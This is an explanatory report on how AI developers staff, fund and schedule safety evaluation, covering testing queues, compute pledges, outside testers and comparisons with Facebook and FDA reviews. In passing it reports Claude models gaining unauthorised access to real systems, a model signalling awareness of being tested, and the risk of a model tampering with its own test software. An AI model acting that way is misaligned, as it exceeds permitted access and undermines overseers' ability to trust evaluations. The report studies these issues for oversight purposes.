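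200 people may still be enough if most of the new employees sell a model that the unit has already tested. If the company hires nobody but releases three times as many models, the unit will be badly overstretched, even though its share of staff will still be 4.4 per cent.

The amount of testing depends on how many models there are, how many kinds of danger the unit checks for, and how many ways people can use each model. Suppose an evaluation unit tests six models a year for three dangers, once as a plain chatbot and once with tools such as a web browser. That makes 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 rounds of testing. If each round takes one person 25 working days, the year's tests take 900 days. After leave, training, repairing the test software and investigating odd results, a tester might have 100 days a year for planned tests, so the unit would need nine testers.

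If the company then lets its models read customers' email and operate their business software, each model can be used in four ways instead of two. The unit needs 18 testers, although the company has the same number of models and hasn't hired anyone else. New salespeople can also add to the unit's work indirectly. Denain and Hutcheson found that roles for helping customers adopt AI rose from 5 to 11 per cent of vacancies at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 per cent at OpenAI. People in these roles look for new uses of the model inside other companies, and some of those uses will need a fresh assessment.

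Developers are quickly adding both models and uses for them. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026 and Claude Haiku 5.5 nine days later, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. On 8 October Google announced a workplace agent that plans tasks and connects to a customer's business systems. Not every release needs the full set of tests. A few checks may be enough for a cheap model that is clearly weaker than one the unit has already cleared, so a manager should weight releases by how much they add to what the company's models can do or reach.

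Monitoring also requires a minimum number of people. OpenAI's 30-minute goal for alerting staff means that someone has to be available at night and at weekends. A week has 168 hours, and a person who works 40 of them also takes holidays and falls ill, so it takes about five people to keep one seat filled and ten to keep two filled. A start-up of 100 people needs as many monitoring staff as a company of 8,000 if both run agents around the clock. The start-up can avoid round-the-clock staffing by stopping its agents when nobody is there to watch them.

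### What changes as a small group grows

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who could talk to each other. Seven people form 21 pairs, 40 form 780 and 200 form 19,900. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later.

An evaluator who sees something strange can tell everyone in a unit of seven over lunch, but in a unit of 200 somebody has to decide that it's worth reporting and then pass it on through reports and meetings. During the Hugging Face incident, the leaders who dealt with the compromised software service didn't know about the message board their colleagues had already seen. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the teams involved, so we can't say that size caused the failure, but growth makes this kind of failure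 more likely.

Managers usually respond by dividing the unit. Five groups of eight people contain 5 × 28 = 140 pairs, and the five group leaders form another 10, so the total falls from 780 to 150. People spend much less time in meetings as a result. But if two groups each hold half of a discovery, only their leaders are likely to connect the halves.

Each group usually has a speciality. One tests for help with biological weapons, another for hacking, and another for deception. Specialists find things that generalists miss, but some dangers fall outside every speciality. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked well and also organised themselves in large numbers. A group that tested only a single agent's hacking skill wouldn't have seen that the agents could organise.

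Recruits also reduce a unit's capacity before they add to it. Suppose a unit of 40 hires another 40, and each recruit takes one day a week of an experienced colleague's time for the first six months. Training then takes up the time of eight full-time people. If the recruits can't yet run tests alone, the unit can do only 32 people's worth of testing, while the growing company needs more than the original 40 could do. Hiring when the unit is already overloaded therefore makes the overload worse for several months. Hiring in smaller batches, or before the work arrives, reduces the problem.

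Growth also changes what experienced people do, because a larger unit has more scheduled tests, more reports to review and more staff to manage. James March and Herbert Simon observed in *Organizations* (1958) that routine work tends to drive out planning, because routine tasks come with deadlines. An evaluator with a report due on Friday will finish it and put off investigating an odd result until next week, when another report is due. This happens even when nobody receives a bonus for reports. That is another reason to keep investigators apart from routine testing, though managers will be tempted to borrow them before every big launch.

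### Evidence from research teams

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tested whether small teams do different work from large ones. They measured whether each of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 replaced the ideas it drew on or added to them.

For a scientific paper, the measure uses later papers of three kinds. Let i be the number that cite the paper but none of its sources, j the number that cite the paper and at least one of its sources, and k the number that cite only its sources. Then:

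disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

The score approaches 1 when later researchers cite a paper but not its sources, and −1 when they cite both. A paper with i = 10, j = 5 and k = 5 scores 5/20, or 0.25.

Small teams scored higher on this measure. As teams grew from one member to 50, papers dropped by about 70 percentile ranks, software by 50 and patents by 30. The pattern also appeared when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, so original people's preference for small groups doesn't fully explain it. Large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas further, and their work attracted more citations.

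Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli criticised the measure in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). Reference lists have grown longer. The more sources a paper lists, the more likely a later author is to cite one of them by chance, which lowers the paper's score even if its idea is just as original. When the researchers allowed for such changes, the link between team size and disruption was very small, and for teams of eight or more it turned slightly positive.

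The study is therefore weak support for keeping teams small. It also treats lists of co-authors as teams, though the co-authors may never have shared an office. And it measures influence on later research, while an evaluator may find a serious flaw that nobody ever cites. The distinction between starting something and developing it is still useful to a safety unit. Building a test system that can run thousands of trials on every new model takes many people, but two or three may be enough to notice a kind of failure that no test covers. Brooks's arithmetic is a better reason than the citation data for not adding people to that smaller group.

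### Facebook's safety staff from 2016 to 2021

Facebook, a company under commercial pressure, hired safety staff on a scale no AI developer has approached. After Russian interference in the 2016 US election, its general counsel told the Senate in October 2017 that about 10,000 people worked on safety and security and that the company would double that number by the end of 2018. It had about 30,000 by then and 40,000 by September 2021. Facebook said it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and expected to spend over $5 billion in 2021 alone.

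These totals need the same care as Glass.ai's. Around half of the 30,000 were content reviewers, who judge posts against written rules, and many of them worked for contractors. Facebook had about 72,000 employees of its own at the end of 2021, but dividing 40,000 by 72,000 would give a meaningless share because only the 40,000 includes contract workers.

A far smaller group, the civic integrity team, worked on elections and political harm. It studied how the platform spread false or inflammatory material and proposed changes to the product. Facebook dissolved the team in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, and moved its members to other teams. Supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the team, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that October that the company had treated the election as safely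 over when it dissolved the team.

Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity work, denied that the company had disbanded the team. He said Facebook had merged it into a larger central group so that the team's methods could help with other problems, such as false health claims. That is a reasonable motive, and a merger can strengthen a small team. But the total number of safety staff kept rising through the reorganisation, so nobody could tell from the headcount whether election work had been strengthened or weakened.

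Haugen had copied thousands of internal documents, which the Wall Street Journal and then other news organisations reported on during 2021. One document estimated that Facebook acted against only 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech. Facebook answered that the right measure was how often people saw hate speech, which was about five views in every 10,000 and had fallen by almost half in under a year. Both figures can be true, because a company may miss most hateful posts and still show few of them to users. A low average also doesn't rule out a small group of users who see a great deal of hate speech.

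The New York Times reported that, according to another document, Facebook devoted 87 per cent of the time it budgeted for classifying misinformation to the United States and 13 per cent to the rest of the world, although North Americans made up only about a tenth of daily users. A spokesman replied that the figures omitted outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. Even with that correction, a user in Ethiopia or Myanmar could not learn from a global total of 40,000 how many reviewers could read the local language.

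Haugen told the Senate that her last team, which investigated espionage on Facebook, could handle only a third of the cases it knew about. The staff realised that even a basic detection tool would bring in many more cases, which she said implicitly discouraged them from building better tools. An understaffed unit can therefore appear to be coping because it has stopped looking for more work. Managers could detect this by planting faults and counting how many the unit finds, since a count of open cases leaves out the problems nobody looked for.

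Facebook said that Haugen's documents gave a selective picture. Mark Zuckerberg asked why, if the company didn't care about harmful content, it would employ so many more people to fight it than any competitor. The size of the workforce shows that Facebook was willing to spend money, but not whether managers accepted advice that would have reduced the time people spent on the site, which Haugen disputed.

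### Engineers on loan

A company can add staff faster by moving people it already employs. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that in August 2026 Anthropic temporarily reassigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. That is more people than Glass.ai had counted in all of Anthropic's safety work in March. A September count that included them could have shown the safety staff more than doubling, even if the company had hired or trained no evaluators.

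Product engineers are the right people for some safety problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes, as part of the background to the move, three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside organisation's test environment. A good product engineer knows how to isolate a network, limit what an account can do and make a system record its activity. It may take much longer to teach that engineer to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities.

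OpenAI made a similar move. In August a senior product executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one person quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. The report doesn't give the total number of production engineers, so a quarter could mean dozens or hundreds of people.

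But lack of staff may not have been OpenAI's main problem. Five people told the reporters that employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, some of them before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Several believed that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme identifying risks and responding decisively. If the former employees are right, the company could have moved engineers years earlier and chose not to. The 2026 change came from a shift in priorities, which the company could reverse.

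An engineer on loan normally expects to return to a product team, whose manager still has a say in promotion, and may hesitate to demand a control that will slow that team down. The new security systems will also need maintenance after the engineer leaves. Before the loan begins, the company should decide who will own each system afterwards and how many posts will become permanent. Otherwise the same small staff may end up with more systems to maintain.

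### AI systems as extra staff

AI models can also increase a unit's capacity, and they do best when someone can easily check the result. When Anthropic's automated system tries to get past a filter, it either obtains the forbidden answer or it doesn't, so a person can confirm a success in minutes. Finding what a long list of dangers leaves out is much harder, because there is no complete list to compare it with.

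Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, modelled what happens to this second kind of work. The title refers to the way an AI's analysis can narrow the thinking of the person who reads it. In the example, an experienced safety engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards in a system, and an AI finds 65 per cent. If the AI writes a first draft and the engineer then searches for the rest with undiminished skill, together they find:

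65 + 35 × 0.85 = 94.8 per cent

Siddique argues that reading the draft weakens the search in four ways. The engineer thinks within the AI's categories, which leaves 80 per cent of the remaining hazards within reach. Checking the draft takes up most of the effort, so only 30 per cent goes into looking for anything new. Engineers doubt findings that the AI didn't make and keep only 70 per cent of them. Finally, managers see how quickly the draft appeared and cut the time for the analysis to 60 per cent. Multiplying these together gives:

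65 + 35 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 68 per cent

With the AI's help, the engineer now does 17 percentage points worse than alone. Most of the loss comes from time spent checking, which by itself lowers the result from 89 to 72 per cent.

Siddique chose these values for illustration and didn't measure them in any workplace. The assumption about checking is probably too harsh, because people tend to find the easiest hazards first, so 30 per cent of the effort should produce more than 30 per cent of the discoveries. Even if it produced 60 per cent of them, the result would be only 71 per cent. The larger weakness is the AI's score, since newer models may find far more than 65 per cent of familiar hazards. Siddique says an AI needs to find at least 74 per cent for the draft to do no harm, but the paper's formula gives about 84.

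The order of the work makes a large difference in the model:

| How people and the AI work together | People | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer, no AI | 1 | 85% |
| The AI drafts, the engineer reviews | 1 | 68% |
| The AI only formats and cross-checks documents | 1 | 84% |
| People and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 3 | 88% |
| The engineer finishes first, then the AI looks for gaps | 1 | 90% |

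The result for separate work needs correcting before anyone uses it to plan staffing, because it assumes three engineers while the result for reviewing a draft assumes one. With one engineer, separate work finds 84 per cent of the hazards, slightly less than the engineer finds without AI in the first row. With three, the AI adds less than a fifth of a percentage point, because the formula assumes that shared blind spots hide 12 per cent of the hazards from both people and AI. Separate work still finds more than reviewing a draft, since three engineers reviewing an AI draft would find only 73 per cent.

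Some evidence suggests that people can do worse with an AI's help. Siddique cites a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment dates from 2023 and didn't concern safety analysis, so it supports the general worry but not the particular numbers.

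The 90 per cent result for letting the engineer finish first also depends on giving that engineer the full time. If managers cut that time by the same 40 per cent, the model's result falls to about 67 per cent, slightly below the result for reviewing a draft. A company that uses AI to expand its safety unit and then shortens the schedule could lose the whole benefit. It is safer to set the time for human analysis before anyone sees how fast the AI works, and to plant faults to check whether people still find what the AI misses.

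## Computing power and time for testing

Evaluators run their tests on the same chips that other staff want for training the next model and serving paying customers. When there aren't enough chips, a manager has to decide who waits. In 2023 OpenAI tried to settle part of that question in advance by promising safety research a fixed share of its computing power.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

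Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. Its chips came out of the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. The team's researchers could ask for more between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused. Leike wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

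Five of the six said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then stopped coming to work. The sixth said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's supply of chips depended on one executive's standing in the company, which is what a public promise ought to prevent. All six spoke anonymously and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, so there are no figures to check their accounts against.

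In a letter published by the US Senate (2024), five senators later asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the pledge. The company replied that it would continue to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Altman wrote that the commitment covered safety efforts "across the entire company".

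The original announcement gives this reading some support, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the contributions were meant for controlling superintelligent systems. OpenAI described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, and said the new team's work would add to it. By 2024 the company was describing a broader purpose, and chips spent on a ChatGPT filter could apparently count towards the 20 per cent.

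The amount was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of chips in July 2023 and tripled its stock every year. It would run 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in successive years, or 4,000 unit-years in all.

| Reading of the pledge | Unit-years for safety | Share of the four-year total |
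|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's output from the 2023 chips, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, reserved for all four years | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI runs as it grows | 800 | 20% |

The largest amount of compute that OpenAI's pledge could mean is forty times the smallest. Readers tended to assume the most generous interpretation, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) still describes the pledge as 20 per cent of the company's compute. If OpenAI could leave most of the spending to the fourth year, nobody could show before July 2027, three years after it dissolved the team, that it had broken its promise.

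### What would make a promise checkable

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its promise of a percentage of compute for safety work should state what the percentage is measured against. A percentage of current compute grows with the company, but a percentage of the chips it owned on one date soon becomes a trivial part of the total. The promise also has to account for differences between chips, since a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one.

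The developer should then define what counts as safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every workload, including its chip-hours and details such as the type of work, the user and the model. The company would sort the work into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify an industry slowdown, but a company could use the same log to show that its safety unit had received its share of computing power. They concede that the basic version wouldn't hold up against companies determined to cheat, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

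A quarterly minimum prevents a developer from postponing its whole contribution. This matters because early work can affect what the company builds later.

Priority matters just as much to an evaluation unit, which needs most of its chips in the few weeks before a model is finished. A unit could receive its full yearly allowance in quiet months and still have no chips for tests before a launch, when engineers are using every available chip to finish the model. A developer that promises computing power should therefore specify which safety jobs take priority over training runs, and when.

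Finally, the developer should name the person who can take computing power away from the safety unit. At OpenAI, leaders with products and training runs to deliver could refuse the Superalignment team's requests. A firmer rule might give the safety unit at least 5 per cent of research compute each quarter, give release tests priority for the 14 days before a launch, and allow only the board to make an exception, with its reasons in writing. The 5 per cent is only an example, since a small evaluation unit might need less and a team that trains its own models for experiments could need far more.

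A guaranteed share of computing power can waste expensive chips if the unit doesn't have enough staff or good experiments to use them. The unit could lend out its spare capacity, provided it can take the chips back at short notice.

### What Anthropic discloses, and who should give up chips

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company wants the public to be able to follow. Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute for safety work between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

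Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent is easier to interpret than OpenAI's pledge because it specifies what it is a share of and the period it covers. It excludes the chips that serve customers, so if research used half of Anthropic's compute, safety would have about 3 per cent of the total. A single week can also be unrepresentative, since a unit uses far more compute while testing a new model than between releases. Anthropic decided for itself which work counted as safety, and it did not promise to keep the share at 6 per cent. Dean and Larsen hope to reduce the error in auditing to 6 per cent. If they mean percentage points of total compute, an auditor might be unable to distinguish Anthropic's reported share from zero.

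A developer that gives safety research more compute has to take it from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers worsens their service but leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that the choice depends on how much customers gain when development is complete. If they gain a lot, delay loses more than worse service does, so it makes sense to take the compute from customers. Below a certain gain, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well.

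In the model's main scenario, taking chips from customers early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Gan assumed both starting risks, so these results are not forecasts. They also depend on how well extra compute turns into useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. The result on timing is more useful. In the model, it is better to spend on safety early, which is the opposite of leaving most of a four-year pledge to the last year. Fixing a constant share before anyone knows which safety methods will work also has little downside in the model, unless the safety work itself makes the models more capable.

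### How long developers test their models

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests for a later model, GPT-4o, into a single week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Senator Chuck Grassley cited the newspaper's report in a letter to Altman, dated 1 August, about how the company policed its own safety (Grassley, 2024). According to The Decoder (2024), press reports of this kind had also prompted the five senators' letter.

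In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given employees and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Some testers had less than a week with the o3 model. A person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities had been discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its process more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, one of the outside groups, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

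Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a more detailed example from 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received an early version on 24 January and a second on 26 January. The model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it would need substantial new experiments to learn much about the model's behaviour. Those would take too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first had access, and asked readers not to treat Apollo's work as evidence for or against the model's safety.

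In the same system card, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software used to test it. Anthropic recognised that a misaligned model could interfere with the software used to measure it. With more time, people could have checked more of the repairs.

These periods aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's six months covered improvements to GPT-4 as well as tests, while Apollo's 12 days covered one outside group's access. A program can also run more trials in a day than a team could run by hand in months, so OpenAI's point about efficiency is reasonable. But automation doesn't shorten tasks such as recruiting biologists for a laboratory study or working out why a model behaved strangely in one trial out of a thousand. When developers report testing periods, they should therefore give the date each group received a nearly final version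 and list the tests it had to leave out.

### What red teams say about their work

Red teams are staff who attack a model to find its faults. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with those who did. Some worked for technology companies, and others for universities, government projects or specialist testing firms. In 11 interviews, participants said red teaming started only after developers had built the software, and in four they said it could come just before release.

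Late testing makes some findings very inconvenient. One tester's team broke into the central computers of a weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the engineers defending the system could not fix it. Managers first wanted to use the team's fake disaster reports to promote the product, but later angrily ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester's manager hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win to save trouble later.

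The testers were often fewer and more junior than the people whose work they attacked. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online retailer thought that established companies such as Microsoft and Baidu could spare more chips and staff for security, while companies trying to catch up put user traffic first. The engineer said their own employer aimed to be the second-least compliant company in its industry, because being the safest would spoil the customer's experience and regulators would go after the least compliant.

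Few of the interviewees worked for leading AI developers, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Several tested shopping, fashion or education products, whose failures would cause much less harm than an AI-assisted biological attack. The researchers also found some participants through other participants, which may have brought in people with similar complaints. The interviews can't show how common these pressures are at OpenAI or Anthropic, but they do show how scheduling tests late can put pressure on testers, since by then a serious finding threatens work the company has already paid for.

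### Why a busy unit falls behind

Tests can be too short even when every manager wants them done properly. Suppose a unit needs two weeks on average to test a model, and a new model arrives every four weeks on average. The unit is busy only half the time, but models sometimes arrive close together and some tests take longer than usual, so a model waits two weeks on average before its tests begin.

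The standard formula is:

average wait = T × u / (1 − u)

The wait for a test is T × u / (1 − u), where T is the average length of a test and u is the proportion of time that the unit is busy. If tests take two weeks on average and models arrive every four weeks, u = 2 / 4 = 0.5 and the wait is 2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 2 weeks. If models arrive every 2.5 weeks, u rises to 0.8 and the wait becomes 2 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 8 weeks, so a 60 per cent increase in the number of models quadruples the wait.

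The formula assumes a single queue, with one model tested at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that models arrive at random, that test lengths vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that the unit has worked like this for a long time. If every test took exactly two weeks, the waits would be half as long. A planned release calendar would shorten them further, although models that finish late would still disrupt the schedule.

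The formula also assumes that everyone will wait, which is unlikely once a company has announced a launch. Suppose models arrive every 2.5 weeks, each gets a full two-week test, and each launch is set for three weeks after the model reaches the unit. About 59 per cent of models would then reach their launch dates before testing had begun. The unit can't allow that, so it shortens the tests. To get an average model through the queue and its tests in three weeks, it would have to cut the average test from 14 days to about nine and a half. Many models would still miss their dates, and the pressure to shorten tests further would continue.

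As March and Simon would expect, evaluators will usually drop open-ended investigation before they drop the standard tests. The company can then publish a complete set of scores for every model without ever learning what evaluators would have found in the missing four and a half days.

A manager can reduce the delay by leaving some capacity unused, though a unit that is idle one day in three looks easy to cut. Teams can also reduce it by sharing work. If two equally skilled teams handle twice as many models from one queue, each is still busy 80 per cent of the time, but the average wait falls from eight weeks to about three and a half. This works only when either team can test any model, so a unit of narrow specialists benefits less.

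### A model of the race to be first

The queue for computing power and testing time is planned around a launch date that has already been set. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines why competitors might choose to rush. In its model, several teams are trying to build the first extremely powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to aim for.

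Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (perfect safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is small, skill matters little and a team can win mainly by taking risks.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

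Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's safe victory with its own, which is worth e × s, so the gain is x × e × s/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it x/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

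s = μ / (n × e)

When this is more than 1, the teams choose perfect safety. With μ = 1, complete enmity and two teams, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With four teams, each chooses s = 0.25 and the chance rises to 75 per cent.

If the teams know their own capabilities but not their rivals', each chooses s = c / (1 + e × (n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team can relax only as far as its lead allows. When it leads the second team by L, it chooses s = L / e, again up to 1. If it aimed for more safety, the second team would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake. These are the chances of disaster with μ = 1:

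| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every column, sometimes dramatically, and adding teams increases it in all these examples. But when teams know only their own capability and care very little who wins (e below about one seventh), going from two teams to three makes a disaster slightly less likely, because the best of three teams is probably more capable than the best of two and can be more cautious.

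Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information increases the danger. In their model, a complete lack of knowledge is safest, because no team discovers that it is behind and needs to gamble. But once teams know their own capability, learning about their rivals can lower the chance of disaster, as in the two rows with moderate enmity, or raise it. When skill matters more (μ = 4), with two teams and complete enmity, the chance rises from 8 per cent if each team knows only its own capability to 23 per cent if all capabilities are public.

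AI developers today are closest to the last column, since they publish benchmark scores and can test one another's products. The model concerns information about who is ahead, so it isn't a good argument for keeping test results secret. If companies also published how long they spend on testing, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, a developer could see that its rivals weren't cutting corners and would have less reason to do so itself.

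Several of the model's assumptions fail when companies release products repeatedly. The race in the model happens once and the winner takes everything, but a real company that launches second can still sell its product and try again a few months later. Companies can also respond to what a rival did last time, so rivals may match a developer's caution as well as its recklessness. A bad release need not destroy everyone, and the developer may instead lose customers or face a lawsuit, which gives it a selfish reason to test. Safety work also carries over between releases, because a unit can use the same test software on the next AI model, while the teams in the race must take all their precautions at once.

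These differences should make ordinary product competition less dangerous than the race in the model, but they don't remove the incentive to hurry. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that developers are in a race for market share that threatens their survival and distorts their research spending. Safety research is expensive upfront and benefits rivals who didn't pay for it, so companies do too little of it. A serious accident at one company would also harm the reputations of careful ones. Trout works for a company that insures AI and has a commercial interest in insurance as the solution, but rivals can benefit from one another's safety research whether or not insurance is the right solution.

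The original model is more realistic if a developer believes that its next system will give it a permanent lead. The developer may then see little value in its reputation with future customers, or in rivals reciprocating later. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask about the testing schedule of a company that talks about a decisive lead while describing its launches as routine.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

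The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decades of records on what happens when experts must judge a product by a deadline. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews, and the agency aims to decide on most applications within a set time. The usual target was originally 12 months and later ten, with six months for priority drugs.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that after the law took effect, approvals became concentrated in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, looking for safety problems that emerged once patients were using the drugs.

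| What happened after approval | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new black-box warning (the FDA's most serious kind) | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved near a deadline as for other drugs. If 1 per cent of other drugs were withdrawn, about 5.3 per cent of those approved near a deadline would be. The intervals are wide because withdrawals are rare, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

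Later that year, economists and scientists at the FDA wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and stood by the main result. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three others revisited the question and found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before deadlines. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines interfered with discussion late in the review. Carpenter led both studies, so the second wasn't an independent check.

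*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Nicholas Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among those approved near a deadline (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). This estimate is smaller than the first ones and more credible, partly because the researchers counted new warnings and safety announcements as well as the few withdrawals.

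The link doesn't prove that rushing caused the problems. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and need all the available time for difficult ones, which would have had more problems on any schedule. Downing and colleagues also found fewer problems among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, so quick reviews aren't necessarily careless. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have at least as many problems, since their reviews took even longer. The 2008 comparison can't test this because it grouped late approvals with early ones.

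FDA reviewers don't work for the companies whose drugs they judge. If a deadline affected even their judgement, it could affect an evaluator whose manager has already scheduled the launch. But an AI developer can often restrict or withdraw a model within hours of discovering a fault, while a harmful drug may stay in patients' cupboards. This reduces the harm from a rushed decision when faults show up quickly and do little damage before then.

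A developer could look for the same pattern in its own records. For each release or major new feature, it would note how many days before launch the evaluators finished and how many serious problems appeared in the six months after launch. It should compare launches of similar difficulty, because testing of a simple update will normally finish early and the update will cause little trouble. One developer may not have enough major releases for a firm answer, but several could combine their records without revealing how any model works.

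## One central team or specialists spread across the company

An evaluator who first sees a model a few weeks before launch can do little to change its design. A company can fix this by moving its evaluators into the groups that train models and build products, where they will hear about problems months earlier. But those evaluators then answer to the managers whose work they judge. A central team avoids that conflict, but other groups may tell it about their plans late or not at all.

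### What each arrangement does well

A central team can compare every model the company is building. It applies one standard, so a "serious" result means the same thing in every report. It also has a head whom the board or a regulator can question, and it is more likely to notice a danger that involves several specialities.

A central team's weakness is that other groups can ignore it. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed a director at a large technology company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He argued that small teams couldn't keep auditing every product, and that fairness issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He was right about the workload, since a team of ten can't follow 50 products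 closely, but his approach leaves each product group to decide whether it has a problem.

Specialists inside a product group can change a design early, when changes are easier to make. Ethics staff in the same study had good experiences when product teams consulted them at the idea stage. More often, the teams came to them after training the model, and everyone rushed to correct it before the launch. But a specialist inside the group reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet, and sees only one part of the company. Groups can also develop different standards, so that one dismisses a result that another would treat as serious.

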